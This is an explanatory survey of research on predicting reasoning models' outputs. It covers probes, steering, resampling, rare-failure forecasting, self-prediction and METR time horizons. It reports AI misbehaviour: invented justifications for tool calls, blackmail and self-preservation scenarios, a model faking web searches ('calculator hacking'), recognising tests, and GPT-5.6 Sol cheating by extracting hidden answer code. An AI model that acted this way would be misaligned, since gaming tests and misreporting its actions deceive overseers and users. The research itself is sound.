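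Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on questions with four possible answers. Probes on a single token's vector did little better than chance, so they used attention probes, which combine the vectors of many tokens and learn how much each should count. They trained these probes on chains cut off at random points so that they could test the probes anywhere in a chain.

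On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, the probes predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved gradually along the chain. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 per cent at every step. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly changed.

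Boppana and colleagues call such chains performative. They measure this by comparing the probe with a monitor, a second language model that reads the text so far and gives the answer if the text has indicated one. If the model reaches its answer through the written reasoning, their accuracy should rise together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates of increase was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the easier MMLU questions and the harder GPQA questions was weaker in that model.

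Each of these outcomes is one of only two or four possibilities. An answer that could be any whole number from 0 to 999 has a thousand, and a model may have to calculate it instead of recognising it. That a probe can tell "tool" from "no tool" is therefore weak evidence that anyone could read such a number before the reasoning is written.

### Predicting that an answer will be right

Several studies of mathematics avoid this difficulty by predicting whether the model's answer will be correct, rather than what the answer will be. If a probe gives a model a 90 per cent chance of solving a problem, a forecaster who doesn't know the solution still can't tell what the model will write. A forecaster who knows the solution can expect the model to write it, but that knowledge didn't come from the probe. If the model is going to fail, even this forecaster usually can't tell which wrong number it will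 give.

A correctness probe may also just measure how hard the question is. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. After four reasoning tokens, a probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 and 76 per cent accuracy. David concludes that the model's own assessment of its success emerges within a few tokens.

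But someone who knew only which group each problem came from could predict success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one, and be right 76.5 per cent of the time, with an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe did detect more than the group, because its AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones. Problems within a group also vary in difficulty, so even these figures don't show that the probe was following the reasoning.

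The study also stopped every answer at 512 tokens, which cut off 566 of the 1,500 chains. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the limit, in which case the probe was partly predicting length. Such limits can greatly affect measured accuracy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that 60.6 per cent of a model's answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2 per cent of the answers that the marking program could read were correct.

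In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe on a model's vectors after the first step of a mathematical chain to predict whether the final answer would be correct. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.59 for a simple classifier that used only the words of that step. The test had 89 problems, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.634 to 0.840. For a 7-billion-weight reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC was 0.686.

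To check whether the probe was only detecting how hard a problem was, the researchers generated five chains for each of 50 problems and compared correct and wrong chains for the same problem. In three of four ordinary models, the probe gave the wrong chains clearly higher error scores. In the fourth, the difference was small. In the reasoning model, the wrong chains got lower error scores, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 14 problems had both correct and wrong chains. The early signal in that model could therefore come entirely from the difficulty of the problems.

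Kirin's main experiment separates the explanations more carefully. It used a looped model with 2.6 billion weights on artificial logic puzzles. Models often state their conclusion well before the line marked as the final answer, so a probe that reads up to that line may pick up an answer already written in the text. To avoid this, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and left out every chain that had already stated an answer by then.

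On the first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, while the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens predicted success no better than chance. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, Kirin combined these probabilities with simple facts about each puzzle, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. This baseline didn't use the model's internal vectors and scored 0.681, and the probe scored 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a true increase of zero.

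When two answers to the same puzzle were compared, the probe still scored the right one above the wrong one in 74 per cent of 73 pairs. A simple classifier that read the same 48 tokens as text did equally well, so the information was available in the text itself. The probe's signal was strongest in pairs where the wrong answer would come sooner, which fits a model that rushes to a conclusion. On school mathematics, the probe picked the right answer in 53 per cent of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

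Probes can also be trained to predict how much of the chain is left. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2026), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided mathematical chains into ten equal parts and trained probes to tell which part a token came from. The best probes for three small models were right 30 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On chains of more than 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell to between 13 and 25 per cent. The researchers warn that a probe can do this partly from a token's position and the usual length of chains, so these scores don't show that the model represents how close it is to a solution.

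The remaining length varied less between continuations than the probes' accuracy suggests. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues stopped chains at various points and generated eight continuations from each. For Qwen3-4B, the fraction of the chain already complete differed from its average by 2.7 percentage points. Halfway through a 5,000-token chain, that would change the total length by about 270 tokens.

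### Cutting, editing and resampling the chain

Probes show what someone can predict from a model's vectors, but not whether the model uses that information. To find out, researchers change the chain of thought or the vectors and see whether the answer changes.

The most direct method is to cut the chain short and make the model answer at once. When Boppana and colleagues did this, the results followed the same pattern as their probes: on MMLU, the model usually gave its eventual answer even after a very short piece of the chain, whereas on GPQA it needed much more. They also tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was confident enough and using the probe's answer. This kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy on both benchmarks, while saving 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU (with a 95 per cent confidence threshold) and half on GPQA (with an 80 per cent threshold). The paper's summary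 gives savings of up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast. Even on hard questions, the answer may be settled well before the chain ends, but only after the model has written a large part of it.

Cox and colleagues replaced whole chains of thought with an ellipsis, using 50 correctly answered questions for each combination of model and task. The answer changed in at most 20 per cent of cases in 18 of the 20 combinations. Both exceptions were on the sports questions, where Gemma 2 9B changed its answer 52 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, Gemma 2 9B changed at most 20 per cent of its answers on the logic questions. Its accuracy there was 24 points lower without a chain, so at least 27 per cent of its correct answers should have changed. Small samples and differences between the prompts may explain the discrepancy, but it makes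 the ellipsis test hard to rely on for difficult questions.

When the researchers instead inserted a chain with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half the anachronism questions. These were among the questions where the chain added least and the probe did best. So a probe can predict an answer almost perfectly even when the model would give a different one after reading a different chain. The answer is "settled" only in the sense that the model's own chain is unlikely to change it.

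Steering changes the vectors instead of the text. Researchers add the direction a probe has found to the model's vectors while it writes. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested this on 100 cases in each setting. At the greatest strength, pushing towards a tool call changed the decision in 62 and 53 per cent of Qwen3-4B's cases on the two benchmarks, and in 21 and 79 per cent of GLM-Z1-9B's. Pushing away from a tool call changed the decision in 11 to 58 per cent of cases. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect was specific to the decision direction.

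The chains of thought often changed to fit the new decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. After steering, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two other language models judged the cases on the first benchmark where Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of those they found that the reasoning contained invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

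Esakkiraja and colleagues treat this as evidence that early decisions shape the chain. But they steered the model throughout the run, so the steering could also have affected the later reasoning or directly changed the final decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own steering tests, and say they had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. The strongest steering towards a tool call changed 62 per cent of its decisions with reasoning and 29 per cent without. If the chain only justified a choice already made, switching it off should have made little difference.

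Steering was much less effective for correctness. When Yuan and colleagues removed the direction associated with errors from the vectors, accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points. Using the probe to choose the best of 12 chains gave Qwen2.5-3B 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for taking the most common answer. Asking the model to revise answers that the probe had flagged didn't help either. Blending the vectors of a wrong chain equally with those of a correct one reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal.

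The last experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because an edit that ruins the output can't show what the original signal did. But the failures are what one would expect if the probe mainly detects difficulty, since a signal that a problem is hard doesn't help solve it.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested how much of a computation a single vector can replace by copying vectors from a finished chain into a direct answer. On average, 17 per cent of the vectors from Llama 3.1 8B's chains and 28 per cent of those from Qwen 2.5 7B's produced the correct answer. Some of these successes mean little, because on a yes-or-no question any vector that reverses a wrong answer counts as a success. Directions calculated from these vectors raised accuracy above that of the chain, but the models still needed to write out calculations. With these directions, Llama wrote about three tokens for a true-or-false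 logic expression, but 39 for a school mathematics problem and 55 for a long sum.

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a predictor to find the directions from the prompt's vectors, without a finished chain, but accuracy stayed at the level of an ordinary direct answer. A better predictor might succeed, but so far the useful information seems to appear only once the model has written the chain.

Another weakness of edits is that they make the model continue text it might never have written. Resampling avoids this by having the model generate many new continuations from a chosen point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared the two methods on decision-making tasks and found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects. Because a model may repeat a deleted step later, they also count how many resamples it takes for the content to disappear, and only then measure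 the effect on the answer. In scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little influence on whether it did. A small effect from a single edit is therefore poor evidence that the answer was settled in advance.

Resampling can also show how tightly the earlier text constrains each step. According to *Thought Anchors* (2025), when a model resamples a sentence that carries out a calculation or expresses uncertainty, it usually writes another of the same kind. Sentences that make a plan or recall a fact are more often replaced by a different kind. The type of the next step is therefore easier to predict in the middle of a calculation than when the model is choosing an approach, but knowing the type isn't enough to predict the result of the calculation.

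### Difficulty, model size and length

Whether a question is hard depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues tested probes on several models using MMLU. Probes on the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. Probes on the full DeepSeek-R1 reached high accuracy almost immediately. A larger model can recall more of the answers, so its answers can more often be predicted without the chain. The same should be true of GPT-6 Astra, which answers many benchmark questions correctly without any reasoning tokens.

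The text gives some indication of which chains matter to the answer. DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains had 0.020 changes of direction per step, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, when the probe was highly confident throughout, and 0.045 otherwise. On a question about the output of some Python 3 code, the probe became 90 per cent confident in the Python 2 answer, then switched when the model wrote about the difference between the versions. Meng's small drafting models also failed most often at such turns. But Boppana and colleagues found that neither the probe's reading nor the text consistently changed first, so a monitor can't rely on these turns to show exactly when an answer is settled.

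The best-supported pattern is that a model's choice among a few options is often readable before the reasoning starts if the model can answer without it, but becomes readable only gradually if the model needs the chain. The evidence for large models comes from a single study of multiple-choice questions, and the other early readings come from models with at most 9 billion weights and mostly from short chains. The tool-calling chains averaged between about 160 and 1,060 tokens before steering, and Kirin's and David's answers stopped at 448 and 512 tokens. Reasoning models now write thousands. No probe in these studies read a calculated number from the prompt before the model began working it out.

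## What can be forecast about a reasoning model's output?

An exact transcript is the hardest thing to forecast about a reasoning model. The final answer is usually easier, the rate of an outcome over many runs is easier still, and average success over many tasks is easiest. The methods for forecasting these targets also differ in how many times the forecaster has to run the model.

### The transcript and its length

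To get an exact transcript, a forecaster has to run the model with the same weights, seed and software. Having the model check a smaller model's drafts saves time, but only by a constant factor. Nobody knows a general method that takes much less work.

To match a model's output exactly without ever consulting the model, a predictor needs almost perfect accuracy on each token, because one wrong token makes the match fail. If it gets 99 per cent of tokens right and its errors are independent, it will match 1,000 tokens in a row about 4 times in 100,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). An even chance of doing so would require 99.93 per cent accuracy, or 99.99 per cent for 5,000 tokens.

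The length of a transcript is only slightly easier to estimate than its wording. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained three small reasoning models to report their progress as a percentage while they wrote. On mathematical problems, the best model's reports were off by 16 percentage points on average. They were more accurate than estimates based on the current position and the usual length of a chain, but the errors generally grew with the length of the chain. The method also works only during a run, so users can't use it to predict how long a question will take before the model starts.

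### The final answer

A problem has the same correct answer whichever method is used to solve it. If a model is reliable on some kind of problem, a forecaster can therefore use the quickest method and expect the model to give the same answer. Suppose the question is how many routes lead from one corner of a 10-by-10 street grid to the opposite corner if every step goes right or up. A reasoning model might write out the number of routes to each crossing in turn. The forecaster can calculate 20!/(10! × 10!) and predict the answer 184,756. If the model gets 95 per cent of such questions right, the forecasts will be right 95 per cent of the time.

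The forecaster gains most when the problem has a shortcut, and some problems, such as a long run of Rule 110, may not have a large one. The method fails if the forecaster can't solve the problem at all, but they may still be able to predict a property of the answer. For example, a reliable model asked to factor a 100-digit number will give a list of numbers whose product is the original.

Errors are harder to predict, even when a probe shows that one is likely, because the forecaster has to reproduce a particular mistake, which may have started with one unlucky token. If the model samples its tokens, this also limits how accurate a forecaster without the random seed can be. If the model answers a question with 42 in 60 per cent of runs, 43 in 25 per cent and 52 in 15 per cent, the best forecast is 42, which is wrong in 40 per cent of runs.

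### Rates over repeated runs

Those percentages can also be forecast, by running the model repeatedly and counting how often each outcome occurs. If an outcome occurs in 30 of 100 runs, its rate is about 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 9 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.09). The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes 400 runs, and reducing it to one point takes about 8,000. At 5,000 tokens per run, the first 100 runs take half a million tokens. But the runs are independent, so with enough processors they take no longer than the longest of them.

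An outcome that never occurs in the sample may still have a rate above zero. If its rate were 1 per cent, the chance of not seeing it in 300 runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the outcome doesn't occur in 300 runs, its rate is therefore below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In general, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million runs.

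Small samples can miss many of the responses a model might give. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

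They used importance sampling, a standard statistical method, to reduce the number of samples needed. They steered each model to make harmful responses more likely, sampled from the steered version, and corrected for the change. Suppose the steered version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give certain harmful responses. Each of those responses counts as a thousandth of a response. If 50 of 500 samples are harmful, the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original would contain no harmful response 95 per cent of the time. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

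The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on models that answer without a chain of thought. They give a formula for reasoning models, but the method may be less efficient for these models. The correction for a whole chain is a product of thousands of ratios, one per token, so a few chains with very large products could dominate the estimate.

A rate also applies only to the exact prompt that was sampled. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. Predicting how a model will behave in use therefore requires sampling prompts as well as responses.

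Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often unreleased models would misbehave in real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took users' conversations with an earlier reasoning model, cut them off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next response. Another model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the responses. After the release, the researchers repeated the count on the new model's own conversations. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecast got the direction right in 84 per cent of cases.

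For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. They beat that assumption mainly where rates had changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

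Another problem with ordinary safety tests is that models can recognise them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a precisely measured rate may be wrong for real use.

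### Rare failures

Developers test a model on thousands or millions of prompts before release, and users then send billions. To forecast failures too rare to appear in testing, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that the model would respond to each test prompt in the unwanted way. This probability can be above zero even if no sampled response was bad. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as they tested more prompts.

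Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. It becomes 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, giving probabilities of 0.2 and 1.7 per cent. Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten riskiest prompts instead of two. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

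The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. With 900 test prompts, the forecast for the riskiest of 90,000 prompts was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all test sizes and models, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Only a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

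Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single forward pass because the sentence is already known. With a reasoning model, many different chains can lead to the same sentence, so a forecaster would have to sample them. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test with repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in three-quarters of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50 per cent.

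The method also assumes that later prompts are of the same kinds as the test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show why this matters. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. If those hundred are of a different kind from the rest, the trend among ordinary prompts cannot be used to predict them. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

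Angell and colleagues had more success with a related forecast of the worst case among 5,400 unseen prompts. But they split a set of reworded requests at random, so most of the unseen prompts were rewordings of requests already in the test. Forecasting for these is much easier than forecasting for a new kind of prompt.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits it. In two artificial settings, a game in which a model must keep a password secret and a grid with hidden traps, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical reduction for a small model was a factor of about 3. Like training a model for parallel decoding, this doesn't help someone who has to forecast the original model.

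### Whether models can forecast themselves or each other

Asking a model how it will do on a task takes far less computation than running it many times, but models are generally too optimistic. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. On one set of command-line tasks, *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the average overestimate ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, to 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, a small one.

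A forecaster could correct for a constant bias in a model's estimates if they were at least lower for harder tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them, and most distinguished the tasks they could solve from the others better than chance. The experiment included reasoning models only with their reasoning switched off, because a model that may reason before giving its estimate can solve the task first and report the result instead of forecasting it. A model that has to forecast its own chain of thought in one pass has the opposite problem, because a single pass is too shallow to reproduce every long chain.

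Knowing which tasks are hard is also different from knowing how a particular attempt will go. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested this in a text game about household chores. In the first few steps, an agent's stated confidence separated tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail with an AUROC of about 0.83. Before the first step, however, its confidence didn't separate successful from failed attempts at the same task. The two untrained agents scored 0.53 and 0.40, no better than guessing, as expected when all attempts at a task start from the same information. Later in the run, the agents' confidence had some predictive value, but a rule based only on the number of steps taken did better.

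Predicting behaviour is harder than predicting success. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave 12 models nine behavioural tests, each with many conditions. In one test, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, with each academic subject as a separate condition. They compared several ways of predicting these rates. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

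| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's estimate for itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's estimate for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

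A model's description of itself predicted its behaviour no better than its description of AI agents in general, and the best predictor did not involve asking the model. For example, Llama 3.3 70B's estimate of how often it would give in to the user was 0 per cent in every subject. On average, models' estimates of harmful behaviour were also 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Larger models and models that reasoned briefly before answering were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

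The high score for other models' behaviour depends on how similar the models are. The score was 0.83 for which subjects a model finds difficult and 0.89 for cheating on tasks, but −0.09 on one test of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow. When models differ, a forecaster has to run the model they want to predict.

Some researchers have found more self-knowledge after training. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Binder and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models trained to predict the same responses. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main objection, that models predict similar models best, and every model is most similar to itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training also changed the behaviour being predicted, so the trained model's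 predictions partly described the model as it was before training. This matters more to a forecaster than the dispute over whether self-prediction counts as introspection.

A model's past choices can also help predict its output. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's beliefs from some of its responses and used them to predict the rest. This worked better for more capable models, whose choices were more consistent across settings. So greater capability doesn't necessarily make every aspect of a model's behaviour harder to predict.

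### Success by length of task

People can also forecast whether a model will succeed at a task without using the content of its run. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relates a model's success to how long people take to do the same task. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It records how consistently the model finishes each one and calculates the model's time horizon, the measure that the post on Astra estimated for answers without reasoning tokens. If the horizon is 11 hours, a rough forecast for similar tasks is that the model will probably succeed at one that takes a person one hour and fail at one that takes 50.

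METR has to run the model many times to measure the horizon, but later forecasts don't require running it again. These forecasts cover only average success on similar tasks. They don't predict what the model will write, and two tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

It also requires a definition of success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. It defined cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The table shows how the model's estimated time horizon changed with the way METR treated these attempts.

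| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The first and last rows come from the same recorded runs, but for a 50-hour task the first implies probable failure and the last probable success. Statistics can't settle which to use, because someone who wants working software without rule-breaking needs the first definition, while someone who wants to know what the model can achieve by any means may prefer the last. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect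 how often a model cheats.

### Runs that depend on tools and other agents

An agent that uses tools reads text it didn't write. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a train ticket and buy it if it costs less than £50. The agent's next step depends on a price that is in neither the weights nor the prompt. A forecaster could analyse the model completely and still not know whether it will buy the ticket, because the forecaster doesn't know the price, not because the model's computation is irreducible.

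The same applies when the outside text comes from another agent. The forecaster needs the other agent's weights, prompt and seed, as well as everything it reads. If the two agents run at the same time, the order in which their messages arrive can also matter. Someone who records every input can repeat the run exactly afterwards, but can't use the recording to forecast the run because it is complete only once the run is over.

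Researchers can still forecast rates over many plausible inputs. Williams and colleagues write that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change something outside the conversation. Rebuilding everything these calls read or change may be infeasible for a test, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The team therefore had another language model invent the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees.

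To test how realistic the replies were, they showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to judge which was real. When the simulator had no aids, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, examples of past tool replies and permission to read from network services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two apart. When rerun in this simulation, the same model misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs.

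A simulated reply can be realistic and still differ from the one the agent will get. The simulation may show that agents buy the ticket in 30 per cent of cases, but predicting whether an agent will buy it tomorrow requires tomorrow's price. The original run is also less useful to the simulator if the new model acts very differently from the old one.

### Guarantees without a forecast

All the rates above describe what usually happens, and no finite number of successful runs proves that a failure can't happen. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of catching it is only about 10 per cent.

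Some properties can be guaranteed for every output even when nobody can predict any particular output. Suppose a bank uses a reasoning model to assess loan applications and wants the final answer to be either "approve" or "reject". After the chain of thought, a program can set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the remaining two before sampling. If the program works correctly, the answer will be one of those two words for every prompt and every seed. This is true even of the transformer built from the time hierarchy theorem, whose choice between two answers no fast predictor can always predict. Similarly, limiting a model to 10,000 tokens guarantees that it will stop, though not at which token.

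Such a filter makes any model weakly predictable in the sense described earlier, because it rules out some outcomes. The filter controls the answer's form but not its quality, so the model may still approve the wrong application.

A program can guarantee more when answers are easy to check. If a model solves Sudokus, the program can pass on only grids that obey the rules and contain the original numbers. Every grid the user gets is then correct, though the user may sometimes get none. No such check exists for the safety of medical advice. A filter for unsafe advice has to rely on another model's judgement, which can be wrong, and developers can estimate its error rate only by sampling.
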